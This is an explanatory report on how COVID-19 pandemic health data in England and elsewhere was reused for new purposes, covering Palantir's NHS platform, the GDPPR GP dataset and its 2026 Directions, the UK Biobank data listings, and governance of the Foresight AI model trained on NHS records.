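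NHS England receives some data with names still attached in the FDP's National Data Integration Tenant. Staff organise the records there and remove identifiers before other parts of the platform use the data. The tenant's impact assessment limited access to identifiable data to NHS staff. *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* (Horton, 2026) describes internal documents, first reported by the Financial Times, that showed NHS England creating an administrative role for outside contractors.

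Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, advises the health service on its use of data but has no enforcement powers. She had reviewed the assessment, and on 3 June 2026 she wrote that "we were not aware" of the contractors' access.

The health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised to MPs on 16 June. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) quotes her as saying that correcting the document "didn't change who has access to the data". If so, suppliers already had this access while the official assessment ruled it out, and nobody outside could object because they did not know about it.

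NHS England admitted the error and apologised in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, which Byrne acknowledged on 28 July. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to support the platform around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access limited to particular projects. NHS England said it checks the access logs monthly, that the engineers do not routinely look at patient data and that they may not use it for their own purposes. The National Data Guardian (2026) wrote in her update that her office could not independently verify that the access was technically necessary. She did not allege misuse and still strongly supported the programme's aim.

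The data in this area concerned matters such as cancer waiting times and virtual wards (hospital care at home), so the episode does not show that Palantir gained access to named pandemic records. But Palantir worked only with coded data in 2020, and by 2026 some of its engineers could reach data that identified patients.

NHS England's current promises are more specific. Its *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* state that the contract bars Palantir from marketing NHS data or using it to develop products, including by training an AI model. They also rule out external research on the platform. The position on GP data has loosened, since care boards may now load GP records they lawfully hold. Nicholson (2026) reported in *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing* that coded data from five practices in Cheshire and Merseyside was entering the local board's version of the platform.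 The 2023 promise covered the national platform and sharing outside local NHS systems, so this pilot may keep to its wording. The GP-derived ethnicity data in the national vaccination dashboard is harder to reconcile with that promise.

### What the NHS gained

The case for the Data Store itself is strong. Decision-makers needed to know where beds were running out, and NHS England argues in *The NHS COVID-19 Data Store* that building such a store would normally have taken years. It also credits shared local data with much of the success of the vaccination programme. In February 2025, Marc Farr told NHS England that the network of NHS data chiefs, for which he was writing, fully supported a national way to connect health data. He treated the choice of supplier as a separate question (Farr, 2025).

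Evidence for the FDP is more mixed. NHS England claimed in a 2023 briefing that the pilots let each trust treat an average of 120 more patients a month. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, reported problems at 11 of 36 pilots, including suspensions. The government put the gain since March 2024 at more than 100,000 additional patients in a 2026 written answer to UK Parliament. The Financial Times found, in an analysis summarised by Digital Health, that a small number of hospitals accounted for much of the fall in waiting lists attributed to the platform.

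The sharpest dispute concerns Optica, a tool that helps staff discharge patients who are well enough to leave. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, found "no noticeable improvement" in discharges. In an unpublished report described in *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026), NHS England replied that the charity had included many short stays, which the tool does not mainly address. NHS England calculated that days of delay among long-stay patients fell by 14.1% to 14.9% at trusts with Optica and rose by 2.9% to 3.5% at the others. However, trusts chose whether to adopt the tool, and those that did may have been working harder on discharge anyway. NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation, and the plan for it is held at Imperial College London.

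In July 2026 the Health and Social Care Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, urged the government to drop Palantir's data platform when the contract allows a break in February 2027. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reports that the committee cited doubts about the platform's effectiveness and a fear that mistrust of Palantir would stop patients sharing information. The government has said it will review the contract before the break date.

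Someone who called the NHS's 111 helpline with a fever in April 2020 could have learned from the government's blog post that Palantir was involved and that the data store would close. The contract and impact assessment were not yet public. Understanding Patient Data's *Data in the time of Covid 19* (2020) records that the government published them that June only under threat of legal action. The caller also could not have foreseen a seven-year platform, though officials wrote that they hoped to apply what they learned from the companies after the emergency.

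### India, Indonesia and Canada

In April 2020, India's government released Aarogya Setu, a contact tracing app that used Bluetooth and GPS location. In May, the government issued a protocol that restricted use of the data to the health response and normally allowed it to be kept for up to 180 days. The protocol was due to lapse after six months, but the government renewed it. In October, the Central Information Commission, which hears complaints about official secrecy, criticised officials for failing to explain who had created the app.

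Officials later turned Aarogya Setu into a general health app that people could use to create a national health ID. In February 2023 a minister told parliament that the government had disabled contact tracing and deleted the data collected through it. By the minister's account, the government reused the app but not the tracing records, which is the approach NHS England promised in 2020. No outside body has published an audit confirming the deletion.

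When some people proved their identity with Aadhaar, the national biometric ID number, CoWIN, India's vaccination booking system, also gave them a health ID. They discovered this only when they saw the ID on their vaccination certificate. The government described the health ID as voluntary, but few people at a vaccination centre would have understood that showing an Aadhaar card could also enrol them in a separate health scheme. Early users of Aarogya Setu, the contact-tracing app, had a privacy policy to read, although the app's data-sharing protocol came more than a month after launch.

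In 2021, Indonesia required people to use its tracing app, PeduliLindungi, to enter shopping centres and board many trains and flights. In March 2023 the health ministry converted it into SatuSehat Mobile, an app for personal health records. The ministry announced the change, but people who had installed PeduliLindungi to go shopping had been given little choice about installing it. Indonesia had no general data protection law until October 2022. A shopper in 2021 could have known that the app recorded visits and vaccinations, but not that it would become the front end of a national health record system.

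The Public Health Agency of Canada obtained data on phone movements that the telecoms company Telus and the analytics firm BlueDot already held, to see whether people were staying at home. In December 2021, a political dispute followed news that the programme covered about 33 million devices and that a tender had been issued to continue it for several more years. The House of Commons ethics committee held hearings and recommended in 2022 that future tenders give people a way to opt out, with clear instructions.

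The Privacy Commissioner investigated separately and found in 2023 that the complaints were not well founded. The agency had received only de-identified or aggregated data, and the safeguards left no serious possibility of identifying anyone, so the data did not count as personal information under the federal privacy law. The committee and the commissioner were answering different questions, because people may reasonably want to know how data about them is used even when privacy law does not cover it. Telus customers could have read about the programme on company and government web pages, but nobody had to tell them directly, and most had signed their phone contracts before the pandemic.

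### Companies that reused customers' details

When pubs and restaurants in England had to record their visitors in September 2020, many hired private firms to run a check-in service. One of these firms, Tested.me, used the contact details it had collected to send nearly 84,000 marketing emails between September and November 2020. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £8,000 in May 2021 for sending them without valid consent.

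The case is a clear breach of purpose limitation. Customers who scanned a code at a pub door knew they were giving their details for contact tracing, and nothing they were properly told would have led them to expect advertising. The ICO acted within months, though a small marketing firm was a much easier target than a health ministry. The ICO's wider record in the pandemic drew criticism. Open Rights Group's *Data privacy and the Information Commissioner's Office during a crisis* (2023) argues that the ICO behaved as a "critical friend" to the government and was noticeably absent from discussion of the Data Store.

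Cignpost Diagnostics, which traded as ExpressTest, sold COVID-19 tests to travellers at airports and elsewhere. In November 2021 the Sunday Times reported that the company planned to sell swabs containing customers' DNA for medical research. Customers booking a test ticked a box to accept a privacy policy, which linked to a research document of more than 4,000 words. That document allowed the company to keep samples, analyse the DNA in them and share the results with universities and private firms, possibly for payment. The company said it complied fully with privacy law, and the ICO said it would look into the report.

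The newspaper described a plan and did not identify a completed sale. Research on such samples could have been valuable, since scientists were trying to learn why the virus made some people much sicker than others. But the consent was weak. Travellers needed a negative result to board a flight, and the request to use their DNA was behind a link in the terms for buying the test. Customers could have read about the plan, but hardly anyone reads several thousand words before an airport swab, which is partly why the law requires explicit consent to such uses of genetic data.

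School closures created a much larger market for personal data. Human Rights Watch, a campaign and research organisation, examined 164 learning apps and websites that 49 governments had recommended for children during the pandemic, and published the results in May 2022. Between March and August 2021, its researchers inspected the apps' code for tracking tools and ran the apps and websites to record what data left the device and where it went. They judged that 146 of the 164 products, or 89%, used data in ways that put children's rights at risk or infringed them. They found that 145 products gave a total of 196 outside companies children's data or access to it, and that most of these companies were in advertising technology.

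The method was well suited to showing where data went, but it could not show what the recipients did with it. A tracker on a lesson page does not prove that a company built an advertising profile of a particular child. The researchers also chose products that governments had endorsed, so the 89% applies to the software that ministries told families to use, not to all educational software. That makes the finding a more serious criticism of governments, which in many cases had also built or paid for the products.

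Parents could have read a product's privacy policy where one existed, but they would have needed technical tools to see the trackers. Few could realistically refuse the product, because for many children the alternative was to miss school.

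## The English GP dataset and its second purpose

Unlike Tested.me, which sent its marketing emails without permission from anyone, the English government issued a new legal order when it wanted to use the GP records it had collected in the pandemic for a new purpose. The collection, which NHS England calls GP Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR), began in May 2020 for COVID-19 purposes only and is still running.

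### What ministers ordered in 2020

Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, the health secretary can issue a Direction telling NHS bodies to collect data. The COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020 took effect on 17 March 2020 and went to NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, which became part of NHS England in 2023. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020* (2020) lists six groups of purposes and allows others. They range from specific ones, such as finding and contacting infected patients, to broad ones, such as understanding how COVID-19 affected access to health services, even indirectly. The last is "research and planning in relation to COVID-19". A study of cancers that went undiagnosed while clinics were shut would arguably fit, but a study of cancer in general would not.

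The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, asked for the GP collection because practices were struggling with repeated requests for data. NHS England's *GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (COVID-19) (GDPPR)* records that on 15 April 2020 they backed a single national collection as a "tactical solution" for the emergency. A month later, each practice received an invitation to take part. In *Covid-19 mandatory data collection* (2020), Londonwide LMCs warned the capital's GPs that the law required them to accept the invitation.

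The collection covers every registered patient whose record contains relevant codes, and those who died on or after 1 November 2019. Each GP practice's software supplier sends NHS England these patients' names, addresses, dates of birth, sex, ethnicity and NHS numbers, along with their coded diagnoses, prescriptions, tests, treatments and vaccinations. Suppliers sent the data every fortnight until March 2024 and have sent it monthly since. NHS England expects the collection to last until the 2020 Directions expire, which depends on a political decision rather than a fixed date.

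NHS England wrote the COVID-19 limit into its contracts. UK LLC's *NHS England dataset restrictions* reproduces the terms for a University of Bristol research database that holds GDPPR records. Research using those records "must be related to COVID-19", and nobody may use them to manage GPs' performance.

### The notices that set confidentiality aside

Reid's doctor also owes her a duty of confidentiality under the common law, which judges developed separately from data protection law. The doctor normally needs her consent, or another legal justification, to pass on what she says. In March 2020 the health secretary issued notices, known as COPI notices, under the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002. Mitchell (2021) explains in *COPI notices extended until March 2022* that the notices set the duty aside for public health, planning and research that supported the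 response to COVID-19.

One notice required NHS Digital to pass confidential records to health bodies and public authorities that needed them. Its last version, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notice under regulation 3(4)* (2022), applied only if the recipient would use the records "solely for that COVID-19 purpose". Ministers extended the notice several times before it expired on 30 June 2022.

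NHS England's *Control of patient information (COPI) Notices* (2022) explained that organisations could go on sharing records after that if they had another legal basis, such as a Direction or the patient's consent. Practices already supplied GDPPR under a Direction, so the monthly flow of records did not depend on the notice. Some emergency powers outlasted June 2022. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* (2022) applied to NHS England and most GP practices until April 2023, and another notice followed in May 2023.

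A separate notice concerned UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 volunteers who have given samples, answered questionnaires and agreed to let researchers follow their health records. Many practices had not released those records, because each had to check the volunteers' consent itself. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* (2020) required practices to hand them over for COVID-19 purposes only. Londonwide LMCs' *COPI Notices extended for a further three months until 30 June 2022* (2022) gives the same end date for this notice as for the others. UK Biobank thus received the GP records in the emergency, but could not use records obtained this way to study heart disease or dementia.

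### Two ways to opt out

Patients in England have two different opt-outs. A patient can register a Type 1 objection with her GP practice to stop it from sharing information that identifies her, except for her own care or where the law requires it. The law does require practices to supply GDPPR, so officials could have overridden these objections. NHS England (2026) says in its privacy notice that it agreed with the National Data Guardian, the BMA and the RCGP to respect them.

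Patients can use the national data opt-out to tell the whole health service not to use their confidential information for research and planning. It does not stop the GDPPR collection, because practices have a legal duty to send the data. The opt-out also generally does not apply when NHS England shares the data for COVID-19 work, though NHS England decides this case by case.

| Patient's choice | Collection in GDPPR | Sharing for COVID-19 work | Sharing with a study the patient joined |
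|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 objection | No | No | No, even with the patient's consent |
| National data opt-out | Yes | Usually yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes, after approval | Yes, after approval |

NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* sets out the 2026 rules behind the last column. Suppose Reid joined UK Biobank in 2008 and later registered a Type 1 objection because she distrusted government databases. NHS England would have no record of hers to share with UK Biobank, despite her explicit consent, because it never collected one. If she had registered the national opt-out instead, her consent to the study would override it. Few patients could be expected to work this out, and no opt-out lets a patient share her record with one study while keeping it out of every central database.

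### Who reviews requests for the data

A university or company that wants GDPPR records applies to NHS England, which consults the BMA and the RCGP on every request. Research also needs approval from an ethics committee. Two advisory bodies consider requests for individual patients' records, whether coded or identifiable. The Advisory Group for Data combines independent specialists with NHS England staff, and the other body represents the GP profession. NHS England's privacy notice calls this second body the Patient Advisory Group, but NHS England's *GPES data for pandemic planning and research (COVID-19) (GDPPR)*, last edited in July 2026, calls it the Profession Advisory Group, which matches its role. A patient who read only the privacy notice could think that patients reviewed each request.

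Neither body can veto a request. If the Advisory Group for Data advised against releasing GDPPR records and NHS England disagreed, NHS England would still make the decision, but it says it would first seek guidance from the National Data Guardian or advice from a national committee on confidentiality.

NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026) contains the minutes of the group's meeting on 4 June 2026, where it considered five outside requests for NHS data and advised against three. One came from Johnson & Johnson's medical devices business, which had offered its general privacy notice in place of one about the project. Members also learned of three approvals that NHS England had already given. Publishing the minutes lets outsiders see when officials depart from the group's advice, which is a check on them, though a weaker one than a veto.

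### The case for using the records more widely

England's chief medical officer, the UK's national statistician and NHS England commissioned Cathie Sudlow to write a review of health data. Sudlow is a doctor and former chief scientist of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), an institute that promotes research on health records. She discloses that she has built and used large health databases herself. In *Uniting the UK's Health Data*, Sudlow (2024) points out that nearly all of the UK's 67 million people get most of their care from the NHS, so the NHS has some of the most complete health records in the world. The most useful findings come from linking records that different organisations hold. For example, to learn whether breast screening improves survival, researchers have to link the screening programme's records with the cancer registry's.

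During the pandemic, researchers did this for whole populations and quickly told ministers how infection and vaccination affected people of different ages, ethnic groups and medical histories. The RECOVERY trial, which relied on health data, showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped patients with severe COVID-19. Sudlow credits the resulting change in treatment with saving hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide.

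By late 2024 she thought the country was losing these gains. Access to NHS England's data often took many months and sometimes years. Researchers could use its national GP records to study COVID-19, but not cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes or dementia. She writes that far too many lives are "unnecessarily lost or ruined" because researchers get existing data late or not at all. For instance, if a common medicine slightly raises the risk of a stroke, a three-year delay in discovering this means three more years of avoidable strokes. Keeping strictly to a dataset's first purpose therefore also harms people, although nobody can identify which people.

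Sudlow also argues that the public supports her position. Surveys and focus groups over 15 to 20 years have found overwhelming support for using health data to benefit patients, provided that people know what happens to it, that it stays secure and that they can refuse some uses. People are warier when companies might profit. She found some GPs more hesitant than their patients, partly because they fear breaking confidentiality law. To address security concerns, she recommends the secure data environment, which she compares to a reading library because analysts work on de-identified records inside it and cannot take them away.

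Pulse's *Sharing of GP data is of 'highest priority', says Government-commissioned review* reports the review's recommendations for GP records. As quick interim steps, the review recommended a Direction within the first few months of 2025 to open GDPPR to research on conditions other than COVID-19, and an extension of OpenSAFELY, a separate research platform. In the longer term, it recommended a national system for GP data and a single opt-out to replace the existing two.

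Her evidence is strongest on what linked data can do. RECOVERY was COVID-19 research in a COVID-19 emergency, so it does not show how much opening GDPPR to other diseases would add. Surveys that find support for health research do not show whether people mind when a government drops a specific promise about their own records. But a government that keeps the limit also ought to say what it expects patients to gain from it.

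### OpenSAFELY, where the code goes to the data

With GDPPR, NHS England holds a central copy of GP records and may release coded or identifiable data about individual patients to approved applicants. OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford developed during the pandemic, leaves the records with the software companies that already store them for practices. A researcher who wants to know how asthma patients fared after infection, for example, writes a program that runs inside the companies' systems. Only totals and other anonymous results come out, so the researcher never gets direct access to patients' records and cannot copy them.

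In July 2025 the health secretary issued Directions that opened the OpenSAFELY platform to research on diseases other than COVID-19. Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports that researchers had completed or started 195 COVID-19 projects on it by then. NHS England's *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025) describes the expansion as a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027. The Directions require NHS England to publish the code behind each query, its purpose, the names of the organisations involved and the results approved for release. Practices have a legal duty to join, but each practice's patient data stays unavailable until the practice tells its supplier to switch access on.

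The BMA's GP committee backed the expansion, praising "a level of transparency with OpenSAFELY not seen elsewhere". The campaign group medConfidential, which defends patient confidentiality and consent, also supports the platform. Yet the expansion lets researchers study patients who have never consented to any research, unless they have a Type 1 objection. Officials may also agree to include patients with a Type 1 objection in individual public health projects. The doctors and campaigners seem to care more about who holds the records and whether outsiders can see what happens to them than about how many people the research covers.

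The safeguards may loosen as use of the platform becomes routine. According to Londonwide LMCs, NHS England has to consult the BMA, the RCGP and the Advisory Group for Data on each study. In April, NHS England (2026) proposed criteria under which it could approve requests without consulting the advisory group each time.

### The Directions of February 2026

The government allowed a narrower reuse of GDPPR than Sudlow had recommended. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) sets out the new purpose, which is to give approved studies the GP records of people who explicitly agreed to share them with that study for health research. The Directions also cover some participants who cannot decide for themselves, where a relative or someone similar advises that they would want to take part. A researcher still cannot use the whole of GDPPR to study dementia in the general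 population. People who join such studies also tend to be healthier than those who do not, so researchers still cannot answer some of the questions Sudlow had in mind.

The Directions came into force on 10 February 2026. Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, told NHS England's board that the Directions required no new collection, because practices would go on sending the same records and NHS England would use them for an added purpose. The argument for the change was that each study had previously needed an agreement with each practice, so many records that patients had agreed to share never reached researchers, even though a GP record is sometimes the only place where a diagnosis or risk factor appears. HDR UK (2026) welcomed the change because GP records hold the earliest signs of disease, from small rises in blood pressure to a doctor's first note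 of concern.

The three studies that applied were UK Biobank; Our Future Health, which aims to recruit five million volunteers; and Genomics England, which studies participants' DNA. NHS England audited their consent processes in 2025 and found them satisfactory. According to NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Service*, a study must also meet NHS security standards, tell its participants that it intends to get their GP data and have the support of its patient groups. If it passes the records on to other researchers, they should work in a secure data environment. In May 2026 NHS England was still processing the three applications, and the service had not opened to other studies.

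NHS England needs a patient's consent to share their records with a study, but not to hold them. Its legal grounds for holding the data are its duty to obey the Directions and a substantial public interest. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* requires practices to supply the records of all patients without a Type 1 objection, including the large majority who have not joined a study. It says the collection is expected to continue until the 2026 Directions expire. If ministers withdrew the 2020 Directions, practices would apparently still have to send in these records every month. The change gave the government a second reason to keep a pandemic database going, which matters more to patients outside the studies than any new sharing.

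### Why critics call it a broken promise

The reuse of GDPPR was authorised repurposing by the definition used so far, and it happened publicly. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, announced the idea in a speech to GPs in October 2024. His department sent a draft to doctors' representatives in April 2025, and critics attacked the plan in the press before it took effect. The government then published the Directions, a notice to practices and a new privacy notice.

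medConfidential nonetheless calls it a broken promise. In October 2025 medConfidential (2025) wrote to the head of NHS England that the "pandemic only" promise was all that distinguished GDPPR from an earlier plan for GP data, which the government had abandoned in 2021 after a public outcry. The letter also complained that the plan spared practices from telling patients about the change. medConfidential's *Process note on the GPES Data for Consented Research Direction* (2026) went further, saying that politicians could now use the records however they liked. That is wrong about the Directions as written, since they limit sharing to people who agreed to it.

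The group has a stronger case when it says the next promise will be harder to believe. A Direction needs only the health secretary's signature, so a later one could remove the consent condition as easily as this one added a purpose. medConfidential warned that Streeting's successors could ignore his promises about a planned single record for every patient. Streeting has since resigned, and his successor can change those promises.

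medConfidential also seems right about what practices had to do. Gray told the board that GPs need take no action in response to the notice. NHS England's own GDPPR page now tells practices that they need to update the privacy notices on their websites.

The medical profession was divided. Pulse's *Government poised to allow GP patient data access beyond 'pandemic only' scope* quotes Katie Bramall, who chairs the BMA's GP committee in England, as refusing to accept any attempt "to hide a new purpose behind an existing collection". GP leaders were already wary, and NHS England had paused Foresight, an AI model trained on GDPPR, that June after they raised concerns. The BMA did not object to sharing records with patients' consent, but it wanted the government to treat the plan as a new flow of data, with its own notice and the agreement of practices. When the Directions appeared, Pulse's *GP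 patient data to be made available for research* reports, the BMA was pleased that the government had agreed to notify affected patients through the NHS app. The RCGP welcomed the relief from liability for GPs and had long favoured sharing with specific consent.

Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, supported the plan. In Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025), she called it the most pragmatic and cost-effective way to respect the choices of people who had consented. Her argument exposes a weakness in the critics' case, because keeping the pandemic-only promise to the volunteers meant breaking the promise that researchers would get the records they had agreed to share. The critics' best reply is that the government could have kept both promises by setting up a separate collection for the volunteers alone, at greater cost to practices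 and NHS England.

The COVID-19 limit still applies to data unless a minister has changed its purpose. At its June 2026 meeting, the Advisory Group for Data noted that NHS England could not use its COVID-19 ethnicity dataset for anything else without collecting the information again on a new legal basis. Members were disappointed, because the dataset is unusually rich, and urged officials to look for a way to collect ethnicity data of the same quality. The limit also has a drawback here, because good ethnicity records help to show which groups get worse care.

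### UK Biobank records for sale

UK Biobank, the best known of the three studies, lost control of some of its data two months after the Directions took effect. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told the study that someone was offering its participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Its staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered already public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One of these advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses.

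In June, UK Biobank (2026) published an investigation that traced the largest listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate had used a colleague's login. A second listing involved Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital, but a dataset connected with it came from a different project in Shanghai, and nobody has explained the link. A British minister named these three hospitals in Parliament. The investigators linked the third listing to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had also used someone else's account. UK Biobank banned all four hospitals from its data.

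UK Biobank's research platform was meant to work like Sudlow's reading library. Since 2024 it had blocked researchers from downloading the original files, but let them take out their results, such as tables for a journal article. No person or program checked that a file labelled as results contained nothing else. The people behind the listings altered participants' records, exported them as results and offered them for sale. OpenSAFELY's users could not do this in the same way, because they never have direct access to the records.

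Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The records had no names, addresses or NHS numbers. Pulse's *No new GP data to be shared by Biobank until security improved* reports that they may have included month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant from its data without the participant's help, but the investigators found little hard evidence on this risk and called for research into it, including how more capable AI models affect it. Their account is also limited because all five of them already sat on UK Biobank committees, and they relied heavily on explanations from the hospitals that they could not check.

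Participants' data had already leaked onto GitHub, a public website where programmers share code, before the listings appeared. Until 2024 approved researchers could download datasets to their own computers, and some projects were still allowed to keep them. The committee made nine recommendations, including tracking down and deleting old copies and setting up a security team to search for participants' data online.

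UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers and wrote to its participants. It also froze the release of new linked health records, including GP data, until it had a system for checking what leaves the platform. It planned to start with manual checks and introduce an automated system in early 2027. NHS England, the government and UK Biobank had agreed in 2025 to keep GP data off the platform until such checks existed, and the new service had not yet begun sharing records. The records for sale therefore could not have included any of the GDPPR data that ministers had reassigned in February.

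## Foresight, an AI model trained on the COVID-19 dataset

Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained an AI model on GDPPR and other NHS records before ministers gave GDPPR a second purpose in February 2026. The model, Foresight, forecasts a patient's future illnesses from past ones. The researchers worked under the COVID-19 limit and inside NHS England's secure data environment. The doctors' bodies that NHS England was supposed to consult about GP data said they had not known about the project.

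### How a record becomes a forecast

The first version of Foresight was trained on notes from a south London mental health trust, King's College Hospital and an American intensive care dataset. *Foresight* (2022) describes how one program retrieved free text from patients' records and another identified the medical concepts in it. The model then learned how those concepts followed one another. The national version uses only coded entries, so its data could include the codes for Anna Reid's prescriptions but not what a doctor typed about her symptoms.

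*Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a set of slides on the national model, shows how the team turned each record into a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list of about 40,000. The list includes the standard codes for diagnoses, operations and clinical terms. Each sequence holds fixed facts about the patient, markers for the calendar year and the patient's advancing age, and any number of medical events.

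Reid's sequence might contain a marker for 2020, one for her age, an inhaler prescription and then the positive test of 9 April. During training, the model takes the sequence up to some point and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the event that followed. If it gave the positive test a probability of 2%, the penalty would be about 3.9, and at 20% it would be about 1.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over billions of events, without anyone specifying which diseases matter.

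The model forecasts by drawing a next event at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the patient's record and repeating until it has produced one possible future. It does this many times for each patient. If a stroke appears within a year in 30 of 1,000 futures, the estimated risk is 3%. The same futures can be used to estimate the risks of other events, such as kidney failure or a broken hip, so the researchers do not have to choose a disease in advance.

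Ellershaw's slides show that Foresight uses only the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, meaning the arrangement of its calculations, and that its training started from random weights. Nothing that Llama 2 had learned from the internet went into it. DESIblitz, a British news site, reported that Llama 2 powered the model, which could wrongly suggest that the team fed patient records to a ready-made chatbot. Foresight has 243 million weights, which is small for a language model, and the team trained it in four days on eight Nvidia chips in the UK.

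The hard part was getting the records and the chips into the same place. Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues write in *Foresight-SDE*, a poster on the project, that they set up the first cluster of such chips inside NHS England's environment, with support from Amazon Web Services and Databricks, a data software company. According to Ellershaw's slides, industry partners could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions.

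### Fifty-one, 55 or 57 million people

Published figures for Foresight's training data differ. The figure of 55 million comes from a preprint (a paper posted before journal publication) that the team released in August 2026. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long attack on the people behind the project, gives the same figure.

| Where the figure appears | People | Medical events |
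|---|---|---|
| Ellershaw's slides | 57 million | About 8 billion |
| Ellershaw and colleagues' poster | 51 million | 13 billion |
| DESIblitz | 57 million | 10 billion, from 2018 to 2023 |
| August 2026 preprint, according to medConfidential | 55 million | Not given |

The 57 million figure probably covers everyone whose linked records the team could access, and the lower figures may be what remained after some selection. Fifty-one million is almost exactly nine-tenths of 57 million, which would fit the common practice of keeping a tenth of patients out of training to test the model on them, though neither the slides nor the poster gives this as the reason.

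Patient selection cannot explain the difference in event counts, because the version with the fewest people has the most events. The poster has about 255 events per person and the slides about 140. The two counts must cover different things. For example, they may come from different years or datasets, or only one may include repeat prescriptions. None of this affects how well the model works, but the gap between 51 and 57 million makes it unclear whether six million people were in the training set.

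Ellershaw counts eight linked datasets. The approval covered many more. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, finds 49 in NHS England's public register of data uses. It also points out that the preprint's list omits the COVID-19 ethnicity dataset, although the preprint stresses how well the data represents the population. medConfidential argues that every project in the programme could open every dataset, so outsiders cannot tell which ones a team used. NHS England runs the environment, so it could look into this.

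### How a heart disease study came to cover an AI model

Foresight used data under another project's agreement. In spring 2020, the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, asked NHS Digital for linked records to study COVID-19 and heart disease. The project was later renamed COVID-IMPACT-UK, and its scope became much wider, covering the effect of any health condition on COVID-19 and of COVID-19 on any health condition. In its minutes for 12 June 2025, NHS England names 16 universities as the controllers and HDR UK as the applicant.

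The agreement came to cover more than 100 projects. Under the centre's working rules, quoted in medConfidential's complaint, researchers sent new proposals to the centre's own Approvals and Oversight Board. The board approved them, attached conditions or turned them down, on average within a month. The centre put a plain-English summary of each approved project on its website. According to the press release, members of the public took part in the reviews. Foresight became project CCU078 and started in 2023, after the main emergency notices on confidentiality had expired.

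Official scrutiny of the umbrella agreement was heavy at first and then declined. The minutes list 21 earlier meetings, from May 2020 to February 2024, at which the health service's advisers discussed the agreement. Only the last came after Foresight had begun. The advisory group that represents GPs had considered the agreement twice, in June 2020 and July 2021.

An NHS England spokesperson said that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the agreement, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). medConfidential says that the group never reviewed Foresight, and reports finding no mention of the model in the published minutes. Both can be right, because the group reviewed an agreement about COVID-19 two years before anyone relied on it to train an AI model.

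medConfidential also notes that the public register said "sub-licensing: no", and reads this as barring HDR UK from deciding who else could use the data. HDR UK could reply that the researchers worked for universities already named as controllers, so nobody needed a sub-licence. But that would leave the decisions with a board run by the applicant, which the register does not list as a controller.

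### The announcement, the complaint and the pause

King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. It described records of 57 million people "from which personal information has been stripped away". Under the same title, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre linked to the university, gave hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what Foresight might predict. Two cabinet ministers gave enthusiastic quotes. medConfidential says that the press material barely mentioned the COVID-19 limit until the outcry, when the organisations edited their web pages to stress it.

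Eight days later, when Foresight was about two years old, the Advisory Group for Data received an update on the project. NHS England (2025) recorded in the minutes that this use of the data was novel, that other researchers might want to do the same, and that staff were working on how to govern such projects.

On 29 May the joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP emailed NHS England. According to Ellershaw's slides, it recommended that NHS England refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. In early June, Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England's statement did not promise the referral. David Wrigley of the BMA said that no patient should fear that a conversation with a GP would end up in an AI model without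 full safeguards on data sharing. RCGP chair Kamila Hawthorne wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

When NHS England told its advisers about the pause on 5 June, it said it had already barred the consortium from starting new projects under the agreement. medConfidential attributes this to questions raised in the preceding weeks, but the minutes do not record when or why NHS England did it. The consortium's board lost its power to approve new work, and the last projects it had under review went to the Advisory Group for Data.

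### Eight projects with COVID-19 in the title

On 12 June 2025, the group considered eight requests to use GDPPR, all for projects with COVID in the title. The group supported four, and a majority opposed the other four, usually because the pandemic was "not sufficiently central". medConfidential says that the group turned down most of them, but it opposed half.

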